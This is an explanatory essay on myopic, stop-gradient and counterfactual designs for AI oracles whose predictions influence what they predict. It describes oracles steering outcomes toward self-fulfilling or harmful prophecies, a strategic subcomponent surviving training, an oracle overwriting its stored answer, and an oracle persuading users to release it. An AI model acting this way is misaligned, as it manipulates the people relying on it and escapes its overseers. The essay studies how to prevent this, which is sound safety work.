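# Myopic and Causally Restricted Decision Theories for Models That Predict Themselves

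## Predictors that affect what they predict

Myopic and causally restricted decision theories are rules for making choices that ignore some of a choice's effects. AI safety researchers proposed them mainly for predictors, or oracles, which are systems whose only output is an answer about some fact or future event. An oracle can affect the world because people act on its answers, even though it looks safer than an AI agent that acts directly. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi and Johannes) considers a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices go up, while a predicted fall makes people sell and prices go down. Either forecast would come true, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one the oracle gives.

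Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a situation where making a prediction can change reality. According to Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. AI adds the possibility that the forecaster becomes very good at exploiting its own influence.

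The proposals try to stop a predictor from reasoning about some or all of its influence on what it predicts. A myopic predictor chooses each answer without regard to its effects beyond some limit, usually the current episode (one question, one answer and the score for that answer). A consequence-blind predictor, in Rubi and Johannes's term, ignores every effect of its report, including the effect on the event it predicts. Stop-gradients treat the influence as a constant during optimization. Counterfactual oracles receive a score only when nobody reads the answer. Under lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), a predictor ignores effects that run through other agents' decisions.

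### Why squared error rewards honesty

The number a predictor outputs is its report, and the report may differ from what the predictor believes. Whoever trains or pays the predictor would like the two to match. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has chance *q* and reports *p*. Under squared error she loses (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so her expected loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

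The last term measures how uncertain the event is, and her report can't change it. The term before it is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. If she believes the probability is 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports it honestly and 0.25 if she reports 0.9.

A scoring rule is proper if an honest report always achieves the best expected score, and strictly proper if only an honest report does. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Squared error (the Brier score) and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the usual training loss of large language models is the negative of the logarithmic score. The theory therefore applies to how these models are usually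 trained.

All of this assumes that *q* stays fixed as *p* varies. John McCarthy included this condition in 1956 when he assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying her can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes him because most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption.

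### One event, two tempting answers

Here is a case that breaks it. A charity appeal either reaches its target by Friday or doesn't, and donors give more readily to an appeal that they expect to succeed. If nobody reads a forecast, the chance of success is 0.5. If the predictor publishes a report *p*, the chance becomes

*q* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

A report of 0.4 leaves the chance at 0.5. Higher reports help the appeal and lower ones hurt it. Putting this *q* into the expected squared error gives

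*p*² + *q*(1 − 2*p*) = *p*² + (0.3 + 0.5*p*)(1 − 2*p*) = 0.30 − 0.1*p*.

The squared terms cancel, so the expected loss falls linearly as the reported probability rises. The predictor with the lowest expected loss therefore reports a probability of success of 1.0, although the true chance is then only 0.8.

The accurate report is 0.6, the solution to *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*. It is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the outcome's probability once its own effect on the outcome is included. It still scores worse than the false certainty, and splitting the loss into its two parts shows why.

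| Published report | True chance | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Raising the report from 0.6 to 1.0 worsens the accuracy part of the score by 0.04 but improves the uncertainty part by 0.08, because an event with chance 0.8 is easier to predict than one with chance 0.6. The predictor is not rewarded for helping the charity. It raises the appeal's chances from 0.5 to 0.8 only because a likelier success is more predictable. With the same slope but a fixed point of 0.4, the best-scoring report would be 0, which would hurt the appeal. The whole effect occurs within one episode, so a predictor that is myopic in the ordinary sense still reports 1.0.

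This effect doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are worlds with exactly one fixed point in which a report other than the fixed point scores better. They also show that when the relation between report and outcome is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except for reports at the extremes. Less influence means less distortion. With a slope of 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the fixed point still at 0.6, the best report is about 0.63 and the true chance about 0.61. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations with five possible outcomes and random linear influence, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 from the truth, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

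A different scoring rule can repair this for yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules under which the report that scores best is as close to accurate as one likes, provided that the predictor's influence has a known bound. But those rules reward precision exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on one might forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. They also prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can achieve arbitrarily good accuracy given only such a bound.

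When a predictor aims directly for accuracy, there may be no accurate report, or there may be several. Boeken and colleagues describe a stylized epidemic in which policymakers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast puts the chance of many cases above one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast then leads to few cases and a low one to many, so every forecast is wrong. If the chance of the event varies continuously with the report, at least one accurate report, or fixed point, must exist. Herbert Simon, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, established this for public forecasts in 1954. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with several fixed points, in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are each accurate once readers have reacted. Under squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected loss of 0.09,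 and 0.6 has a much higher one, so the score doesn't favor the report that probably leaves the bank safe over the one that probably ruins it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which advocates a purely predictive "Scientist AI", concedes that such a system could in effect choose freely among self-fulfilling prophecies.

An accurate forecast is not necessarily useful. Perdomo proves that a learner can efficiently find well-calibrated predictions no matter how those predictions influence outcomes, but also constructs a case in which perfectly calibrated predictions explain none of the variation between outcomes. So telling an oracle to report fixed points is better than telling it to minimize the loss, but it leaves open which fixed point the oracle should report and whether anyone should want that one.

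### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), from the sequence *Partial Agency*, explores the same incentive in a forecasting system with far more influence than the predictor in the charity example, which has one question and one way to affect the outcome. The system is built only to maximize accuracy, but people trade and vote on its answers, so its answers shape events. A narrator comes to fear that the system could favor a world of permanent oppression simply because it would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error", a line quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*. Later in the story, a cluster of connections inside the system that thinks strategically survives training because the useful information it supplies outweighs the errors it introduces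 for its own ends.

A predictor and the person it predicts can drift toward self-fulfilling predictions even if the learning algorithm never searches for them. Demski described how this can happen in the discussion under John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). If a person often does whatever the system predicts he will do, the first predictions make his behaviour slightly more regular. The system then learns these regularities, especially the ones that worked as suggestions, and his behaviour becomes more regular still.

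A parable can make an argument about incentives, but it isn't evidence about actual systems. The real cases in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* mostly involve human forecasters and markets. For example, a 2014 projection of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases helped set off the international response that kept the number far lower. These cases show that forecasts affect events, but not whether a trained model would learn to exploit this, which depends on its training.

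### Models that learn from an overseer who consults them

A predictor can also run into its own influence without any public audience. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wanted a way to train models on tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge, such as designing a transit system. Their method goes round a loop:

1. A person, the overseer, receives a hard question and splits it into subquestions.
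2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The overseer reads those answers and composes an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model to predict the overseer's final answer directly, and the loop starts again with the improved model.

The first three steps are amplification, since the overseer with helpers can do more than the overseer alone. The last is distillation, which trains one model to do the work of the whole team. Early on, the model answers at random and the overseer does everything. Then the model learns the easy answers, which lets the overseer handle slightly harder questions, and so on. Christiano and colleagues describe the model as chasing a moving target, because the overseer's answers improve as the model does.

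The prediction target changes as the model changes, because what the overseer writes in step 3 depends on what the model answered in step 2. A model that predicts the overseer well must therefore account, at least implicitly, for what some version of itself will say. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the limit of perfect prediction, in which the model answers as a human would who can consult the model, which answers as a human would who can consult the model, and so on without end. Paul Christiano named this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an enormous tree of people who ask one another questions. Reaching it would take infinite data and an infinitely large model, so it serves as an ideal to reason about.

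Hubinger also recognized this incentive. A model that picks its outputs for their consequences might simplify its answers to make the human who consults it easier to predict. Suppose it returns a bland subanswer and the overseer falls back on a stock reply. The model then predicts that reply with hardly any loss, but the person who asked the question gets a worthless answer. The overseer plays the same role here as the donors in the charity appeal example.

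It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, because iterated amplification has had little testing. Christiano and colleagues tested it on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hard-coded procedure standing in for the human. It learned the tasks almost as fast as ordinary supervised learning did from correct answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) surveyed related techniques and still listed iterated amplification among those that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

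### Causal diagrams and decision theories

A causal diagram helps specify which effects a predictor should ignore. It has a node for each quantity and an arrow for each direct influence. For the charity appeal, the arrows run from the report to the donors' decisions to the outcome. To find what a report would cause, one sets the value of the report node, removes any arrows leading into it and follows the arrows leading out. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the effects found this way. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises it as "Choose the action with the best causal effect." Evidential decision theory treats the act as evidence and weighs each outcome by its probability given that act. The two theories usually agree, but they disagree in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, where two people who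 think exactly alike sit in separate rooms and each must choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because one person's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate too. CDT recommends refusing, because neither person's choice can affect the other's.

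A predictor whose copies face the same question is in much the same position as the twins, and CDT will keep it from treating its own answer as a way to influence theirs. CDT does not help with the charity appeal, where the report causally influences the donors, so a causal and an evidential reasoner both report 1.0. Any remedy has to make the predictor disregard a causal effect that CDT takes into account.

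### Three questions for any restriction

It is hard to say exactly what a restriction should remove. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that forecasts the effects of its own published answers but never selects an answer for the sake of those effects. A consequence-blind predictor ignores those effects entirely. In the charity appeal example, the first predictor would answer 0.6, the fixed point. The second might answer 0.5, the chance if nobody reads the report, or some other number that depends on what it assumes in place of its own influence. So the first thing to check about a restriction is whether it is coherent, meaning that it picks out a definite answer and that a system can follow it without believing falsehoods that spoil its other predictions.

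To produce this disposition, Bengio and colleagues rely on a training process that never uses the consequences of deployed answers as a signal. But if a model learns only from historical data, its training includes no cases in which its answer affected the outcome, so many different dispositions fit the data equally well.

This approach has two drawbacks. A forecast of 0.5 is wrong by five percentage points as soon as the charity publishes it, and a model that cannot reason about how others will respond to its answers may be unable to do some of the work people wanted an oracle for.

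## Partial agency and stop-gradients

In the charity example the report *p* affects the predictor's loss in two ways. It enters the scoring formula directly, and it sways the donors, who change the chance *q* of success. The expected squared error *p*² + *q*(1 − 2*p*) contains both effects, so one can work out how fast the loss changes through each of them as the report rises:

- directly, with *q* held constant: 2(*p* − *q*) = *p* − 0.6
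- through the donors: 0.5(1 − 2*p*) = 0.5 − *p*

The two parts of the gradient always add up to −0.1, so a higher report always lowers the loss, and the predictor ends at 1.0. If it ignores the donors' part, only *p* − 0.6 remains. This is negative below 0.6 and positive above, so the loss seems lowest at 0.6, the accurate report.

Demski called this pattern partial agency in a 2019 essay. An agent's payoff is *U*(*x*, *y*), where *x* and *y* are both its policy, the rule by which it chooses. A full agent picks the *x* that maximizes *U*(*x*, *x*), while a partial agent optimizes only the first argument and takes the second as given. The partial agent settles on a policy *r* such that *x* = *r* maximizes *U*(*x*, *r*), so *r* is the best response to a situation that *r* itself helped to create.

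A stop-gradient is a programming instruction that passes a number through a calculation unchanged but makes the optimizer treat it as a constant. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) points out that no mathematical function does this, since a function that returns its input can't have a slope of zero everywhere. The paper treats the stop-gradient as a notational convention borrowed from machine-learning software.

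### Agents that leave influence unused

Many agents in game theory are partial agents. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 10. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each goes straight one time in ten and loses 0.1 on average. That makes sense for a single round between strangers. But once other drivers know someone's habits, a driver who always goes straight makes them swerve and gains 1 every time. A driver playing the equilibrium ignores this effect of their strategy on people who know it. Demski finds it odd to train an agent to play this way if one expects others to learn its strategy and react.

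Beliefs should also adjust to fit the world, and not the reverse. If someone's beliefs and the world disagree, changing either would close the gap, and a measure of the mismatch does not distinguish between the two changes. But a person who believes the house is cold should not open the windows to make that true. The restriction is what we want here, and Demski does not think it is a crude handicap. For values the direction reverses, so an agent that dislikes the state of the world should change the world and not its preferences.

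Demski's third example is the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory is more partial because it doesn't count the correlation between twins' choices as influence. Researchers who want agents to cooperate with their twins are removing a restriction, while those who want an AI that leaves its off button alone and doesn't manipulate people are trying to add one. Demski had mostly been in the first group, because he expected the pressure toward full agency to undo any such restriction.

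This leads to what Demski calls the partial agency paradox. Suppose a selection process, such as training, a market or evolution, is meant to reward influence through only one channel. The process can't detect the use of other channels, so it seems unable to prevent it. An agent that used every channel would do better and should eventually dominate. Yet people form beliefs by looking at the world, and short-sighted agents are common. Demski tentatively answers that selection processes reward partial agency by default, because learning depends on repeated episodes.

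He also suspected that the concept was confused. Declining to tamper with its own preferences doesn't seem to make an agent partial, and a short-sighted agent may just have short-sighted preferences.

### Several restrictions called myopia

Most of the AI safety literature discusses partial agency under the name of myopia, and the word covers restrictions that come apart in practice.

The simplest is a time limit: the agent counts everything up to some horizon and nothing after it. Discounting is a smoother version, in which a reward *k* periods away counts for *c*^*k* of its value. Setting *c* to zero leaves only the current period. Xu and Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) calls this time-limited myopia and describes it as a discount rate of zero, although an economist would call it a discount factor of zero. (An economist's zero discount *rate* means no discounting at all.)

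A myopic objective still needs a specified period length. Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) distinguishes per-step from per-episode myopia. In the scheme it proposes, one model predicts what a person will conclude about a question, and a second model supplies arguments and earns a reward for each shift in that prediction. If the second model plans several turns ahead, it may reveal its evidence gradually to earn more reward. If it optimizes only for the current turn, it should reveal everything at once. In a debate between two models, each debater has to plan for the whole debate, so it can be myopic only per episode, ignoring later debates. Hubinger expected per-step myopia to be easier to verify, because an inspector would only have to find out whether a model plans over several steps at all, whereas verifying per-episode myopia requires finding out where its planning stops.

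Three temptations are enough to separate these restrictions from one another and from consequence-blindness.

| Restriction | Report 1.0 on the charity appeal? | Hold evidence back for a later turn of the same exchange? | Answer Monday's question badly to make Tuesday's easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-week time limit | yes | yes | yes |
| Per-episode myopia | yes | yes | no |
| Per-step myopia | yes | no | no |
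| Consequence-blindness | no | no | no |

A discount factor of zero has no row of its own because it amounts to per-step or per-episode myopia, depending on the period.

A system can be consequence-blind without being short-sighted, even though the table makes consequence-blindness look like the strictest form of short-sightedness. Language models are an example, according to *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023). A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and training shapes its computation at each token partly to help with later ones. Training therefore doesn't make the model per-step myopic, since it can give up some accuracy on the current token to predict the rest of the passage better. But because people wrote the training text beforehand, the model's predictions can't change what comes next, and training never rewards it for steering the text toward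 something easy to predict.

Caspar Oesterheld gave a toy model of this in the discussion of that essay. One component summarizes a question, and two others use the summary to predict a first answer and then a second. Suppose the second answer is always 0 when the first is 0, but is hard to predict when the first is 1. A system that steered would predict 0 too often for the first answer. Training doesn't reward this system for doing so, because the last component receives the true first answer during training rather than the system's guess. But if capacity is scarce, training will favor a summary that makes the first prediction somewhat less accurate in order to improve the second.

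A model under any of these restrictions can still reason about the future. To predict the next move in a chess game, it may have to compute how the opponent will respond several moves later, even if its score depends only on the next move.

A model with a short horizon can still change the world to fit its answers, as Wei Dai pointed out in the discussion of Demski's essay. For example, a model that chooses outputs to minimize its recorded loss could output a string that exploits a flaw in the computer and overwrites the stored correct answer, within a single question. Demski agreed that myopia may be a weaker condition than requiring a model to fit its answers to the world.

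A short horizon may not even produce short-sighted choices. Xu and Hubinger describe a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about this episode will still refrain from pressing if it reasons that its predecessor thought exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and its reward in this episode is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and its reward is 0. A causal reasoner would press, since the predecessor's choice is already made. Uncertainty about one's place in the sequence can have a similar effect. If pressing reduces reward by 10 in every episode after the thousandth, an agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being in one of those episodes will not press.

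### An attempt at a definition

A few weeks after his first essay, Demski tried to find a definition covering the whole cluster. An ordinary objective assigns each reward one weight, while his generalized objective gives each decision *n* its own weight for each reward *i*. In the extreme case, which he called absolute myopia, decision *n* gives full weight to reward *n* and none to any other. He proposed calling an objective myopic if no single set of weights could serve for all the decisions. Such an agent is inconsistent over time, because today's decision sacrifices reward that has more weight in tomorrow's decision.

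The definition does not cover the charity case, where even an absolutely myopic agent should report 1.0. Demski therefore considered defining myopia more broadly, as refusing certain Pareto improvements (changes that improve some rewards and worsen none). This can include refusing to profit from self-fulfilling prophecies. But one can't build a system from this definition, because it only describes what the agent fails to do.

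He considered both definitions provisional. When a reader complained that the essay never clearly defined its subject, he replied that he was using "myopia" to keep a set of related cases in mind, and that any definition so far, including his own, was probably too hasty. He had introduced the term "partial agency" partly so that people wouldn't assume he meant one of the better-defined notions. In *Myopia Mythology* (2025) he still describes myopia as a cluster of things, but he argues that far-sighted agents need it, because any such agent needs a model of the world, and a good world-model answers each question as well as it can in isolation.

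So "make the predictor myopic" is still underspecified. But the stop-gradient version has an exact definition for predictors that output probabilities, and one can prove theorems about it.

### Optimal reports and stable reports

Let *S*(*p*, *q*) be the expected score of report *p* when the event has chance *q*. Higher is better, so for squared error *S* is the expected loss with a minus sign in front. Let *f*(*p*) be the chance of the event once *p* is public, which is 0.3 + 0.5*p* for the charity. Oesterheld and colleagues take two notions from the work on performative prediction:

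- A report *p* is performatively optimal if it maximizes *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*)), where the chance moves with the report.
- A report *r* is performatively stable if *p* = *r* maximizes *S*(*p*, *f*(*r*)), where the chance stays at the value that *r* produced.

The second is Demski's partial agent applied to forecasting. In the charity example, a report of 1.0 is optimal but not stable. Publishing it makes the chance 0.8, and if the chance were fixed at 0.8, a report of 0.8 would have a loss of 0.16 instead of 0.20. A report of 0.6 is stable because it produces a chance of 0.6, and every other report has a higher loss against that chance.

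Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. Suppose first that *r* is a fixed point, so the true chance *f*(*r*) equals *r*. A proper rule gives the best expected score to a report of the true chance, so no other report does better against *f*(*r*), and *r* is stable. Now suppose that *r* is stable, so it scores best when the chance is *f*(*r*). Under a strictly proper rule, only the report *f*(*r*) does that, so *r* = *f*(*r*).

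This holds for every strictly proper rule and any number of outcomes, a much stronger result than redesigning the scoring rule could achieve. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a stable report exists, and none does in the epidemic example, where every forecast is wrong.

### The oracle game

Treutlein and Hudson also describe the stop-gradient as a game between two players. The first player chooses the report *p* and gets the score *S*(*p*, *q*). The second chooses a belief *q* and does best by setting it to *f*(*p*), the true probability given the report. We can picture the players as two modules of an oracle, one that writes the answers and another that models the world.

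If both move at the same time, each takes the other's choice as given. The reporter's best move is *p* = *q* and the modeler's is *q* = *f*(*p*), so the game's equilibria are the fixed points, where *p* = *f*(*p*). For the charity, the only fixed point is 0.6.

The result depends on the order of moves. If the reporter moves first and knows that the modeler will respond, it can work out that a report of 1.0 leads to a belief of 0.8, and it again maximizes *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*)). The same two modules with the same payoffs then produce the false certainty. Splitting an oracle into a part that answers and a part that believes therefore works only if the answering part doesn't anticipate how the believing part will react, and nothing in the game explains why a capable module wouldn't anticipate that.

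Causal decision theory gives one possible reason. Treutlein and Hudson consider an agent that believes its report causes its score but is only correlated with the chance of the event. This would be true if donors never saw the report and acted on a good guess of what it would be. A causal reasoner holds the donors' guess constant and looks for a ratifiable choice, one that still seems best after the agent learns that it has made it. Only the equilibria of the game are ratifiable. This reason does not apply when donors read the report.

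### How a predictor reaches a fixed point

The simplest procedure is repeated best response. The predictor starts with some report, works out the chance that this report would produce, reports that chance instead, and continues. From 0.5, the chance if nobody reads a forecast, the reports for the charity are

0.5, 0.55, 0.575, 0.5875, …

and they approach 0.6. The distance to 0.6 halves each time because the slope of *f* is 0.5. In general, if *f* never changes by more than some fraction *L* < 1 of the change in the report, the distance shrinks at least by the factor *L* at each step, and the reports converge from any starting point. The procedure can run inside a predictor before it answers, or in public over a series of weekly appeals.

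It can fail when the slope is larger. Imagine a contrary audience for which *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*. The accurate report is 0.5, but a predictor that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.6, then back to 0.4, and so on forever. Smaller steps solve this. Instead of jumping to the new chance, the predictor can move a little way in the direction that improves its score with *q* held constant. Oesterheld and colleagues show what that direction is. Write *G*(*p*) for the expected score of an honest report when the chance is *p*. Every differentiable proper score for a yes-or-no event has the form

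*S*(*p*, *q*) = *G*(*p*) + *G*′(*p*)(*q* − *p*),

and its slope in *p*, with *q* held constant, is *G*″(*p*)(*q* − *p*). For squared error *G*″ is 2. As long as *G*″ is positive, the predictor always moves from its report toward the chance that the report produces, and it stops only where the two agree. With small enough steps, the predictor facing the contrary audience settles at 0.5.

Some training algorithms compute this restricted slope and others estimate the full one, which leads to 1.0 for the charity.

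The way performance is measured can also impose a restriction of this kind. A predictor's regret is its shortfall against the best alternative report. If the predictor reports 0.6 every week, its regret is zero when the actual chances are held fixed, because no other report would have done better. If alternative reports can also change the chances, reporting 1.0 would have lowered its loss by 0.04 a week. Oesterheld and colleagues use the first kind of regret and show that, under mild conditions, a predictor's average regret goes to zero in the long run exactly when its average error does.

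Prediction markets get close to the same result without anyone ignoring anything. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, each trader submits a probability, the market publishes the average weighted by capital, and a proper rule scores each trader on his own number. A trader with little capital hardly moves the average, so he can gain almost nothing by steering it. Applied to the charity with traders of equal size, the model gives these equilibrium prices:

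| Traders | Market price | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

One large trader is enough to spoil this. The small traders would still predict the outcome accurately, but the published price would be wrong.

### Honest reports that still move the world

Treutlein and Hudson give two reasons to prefer an oracle with a stop-gradient over one that maximizes its score. The stop-gradient oracle's reports match its beliefs, so people can base decisions on them. It also doesn't select among fixed points to achieve any goal.

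The newspaper that forecasts a bank run illustrates the second reason. Its accurate reports, which are the fixed points of *f*, were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring fixed point is always the lowest or the highest, so a score-maximizer that had to choose among fixed points would never choose 0.6. If the highest were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the maximizer would choose it and probably ruin the bank, because a run with probability 0.95 is easier to predict than one with probability 0.1. A predictor that uses repeated best response never compares the fixed points' scores. In their formula for the bank, the slope of *f* is 0.4 at the lowest fixed point and 0.64 at the highest, so nearby reports converge to both. The slope at 0.6 is about 1.2, so nearby reports move away from it. A predictor that starts at 0.5 therefore ends at 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7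 ends at 0.9.

The bank's survival now depends on a first guess. That is better than having an oracle that pursues predictability, particularly if the oracle is very capable and has many prophecies to choose from, but it is not safe on its own. Treutlein and Hudson's case for the stop-gradient rests on situations where there is a single, harmless fixed point or where most fixed points are harmless. An operator who knew the curve could start the search at 0.2 and probably save the bank, but operators usually ask the oracle because they don't know how people will react.

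The prediction also still influences the outcome. When the charity publishes 0.6, the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The predictor includes this effect in its beliefs but ignores it when comparing possible answers. A consequence-blind predictor ignores it in both cases. Rubi and Johannes describe an intermediate case, an oracle that believes people will consult some oracle but not that it is the one they will consult. If it expected the consulted oracle to report 0.55, it would answer 0.575.

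Treutlein and Hudson add that the search for a fixed point can itself shape outcomes, perhaps badly. They conclude that the safest oracles would predict only things they can't affect.

### The backwards-facing oracle

Stuart Armstrong's 2018 backwards-facing oracle shows what a stop-gradient looks like in ordinary machine learning. It arose from a conversation in which Paul Christiano asked whether an oracle needed any special protection against manipulation, or whether it might be enough to fit a function to past questions and outcomes and apply it to the next question. Such an oracle treats past outcomes as fixed data, although its own answers helped to produce them, and does not search for the answer that will score best in the future.

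For a series of identical charity appeals, the best fit is the average success rate so far. Each new outcome pulls this average toward the chance of success that the last report produced, so the average moves slowly to 0.6. If the oracle's starting estimate of 0.5 counts as one past appeal, and random variation between appeals averages out, the oracle needs about eighty appeals to reach 0.5875. Repeated best response gets there in three steps. Treutlein and Hudson prove a more general result. Under standard smoothness conditions, if an oracle learns by gradient descent on its average past loss and its reports converge, they converge to a fixed point.

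Armstrong showed that this oracle doesn't simply minimize its loss. Suppose the average outcome is the square of the report. Then 0 and 1 are both fixed points, but a report slightly below 1 produces a lower outcome, which lowers the next report, and the reports eventually fall to 0. This happens even if outcomes near 1 are less noisy and would give the oracle a lower loss.

Armstrong hoped that the same mechanism would rule out manipulation. An answer could encode a computer program and a persuasive message telling people to run it, where the program makes the answer come true. Such an answer is a fixed point, but a slight change to it would break the program, so an oracle that approaches fixed points gradually should almost never land on it. Wei Dai objected that this relies on the oracle generalizing badly. He argued that a more capable learner could infer that such answers exist without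 having come near one, and that an oracle that couldn't would fall behind other AI systems. Armstrong later accepted that there are smoother routes to manipulation and that his argument was wrong.

The oracle can also learn false explanations of outcomes, because it doesn't count its own past answers among the possible causes. In the bank example, suppose the early forecasts happened to be near 0.1 on even days and near 0.9 on odd days, and the outcomes followed the forecasts. The oracle could infer that odd days cause bank runs and forecast accordingly. Its forecasts would then be accurate and appear to confirm the theory every day, even though the theory was wrong. With more varied questions, the oracle might find many such patterns and never settle on anything. Armstrong came to think that all self-confirming oracles have problems, and he returned to his earlier design, which scores an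 oracle only on answers that nobody has read.

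## Counterfactual oracles

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one answer it could give would trick or persuade its users into releasing it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximizes reward will give that answer. Always switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer removes the incentive to manipulate readers, but also any incentive to answer well. The counterfactual oracle keeps the switch-off and adds a rare event in which a machine checks the answer and no person ever reads it.

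An episode goes as follows:

1. A person asks for the value of some quantity *F* that the world will later reveal, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle writes an answer *o*, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure, the event *E*, has a small probability, say one in a hundred.
4. If erasure happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits until a source chosen in advance gives the value of *F*, and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule *S*(*F*, *o*).
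5. If erasure doesn't happen, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

People read 99 answers out of 100, and the oracle earns nothing from any of them. Its reward is

*R* = *I*_E · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*_E is 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise.

### Why the best answer ignores its readers

Call the probability of erasure ε, and write *m* for E(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's scoring rules have the form already given for yes-or-no events, applied here to any number *F*:

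*S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*),

where *g* is any strictly convex, differentiable function. Since published answers earn nothing, the expected reward is ε times the expected score given erasure. The factor ε shrinks the reward for every answer equally, so it has no bearing on which answer is best.

The score is linear in *F*, so its expectation depends on *F* only through the mean. That mean is *m* whatever the oracle writes, because an answer that nobody reads can't change *F*. The expected reward is therefore

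ε[*g*(*o*) + (*m* − *o*)*g*′(*o*)].

The expression in brackets is the height at *m* of the tangent to the curve *g* at *o*. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch. So the height is greatest when *o* = *m*, and the oracle's best answer is E(*F* | *E*).

For the charity appeal, *F* is 1 if the appeal reaches its target and 0 if it doesn't. When nobody reads the report, the chance of success is 0.5, so the expected squared error in an erased episode is (*p* − 0.5)² + 0.25. The oracle minimizes this by reporting 0.5. A report of 1.0, which had the lowest loss when published answers counted, now has a loss of 0.50 instead of 0.25. The charity then publishes 0.5, and the chance of success rises to 0.55.

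| Predictor | Report | Chance once published | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes its score on published answers | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Stop-gradient | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The design also covers questions that ask for the most likely of several possibilities. The oracle names one and gives its probability, and the automatic system scores that probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke require *g* to be increasing so that naming a more likely possibility scores higher on average. With *g*(*o*) = *o*², naming a possibility that has chance 0.6 scores 0.36 on average and naming one that has chance 0.1 scores 0.01, so the oracle names the most likely one. Under plain squared error, it could name something impossible, give it probability 0 and get a perfect score.

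### An answer about a different world

A counterfactual oracle has a definite answer even when no report would be accurate once published, or when more than one would be. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, points out that its answer is also easy to interpret. It is what people would have observed if they hadn't seen the prediction, so the definition isn't circular.

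In the epidemic example, where every published forecast is wrong, the counterfactual oracle reports a high chance of many cases because nobody would impose distancing without a forecast. Policymakers read this, impose distancing and prevent the outbreak, so the forecast is wrong but very useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues more generally that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves.

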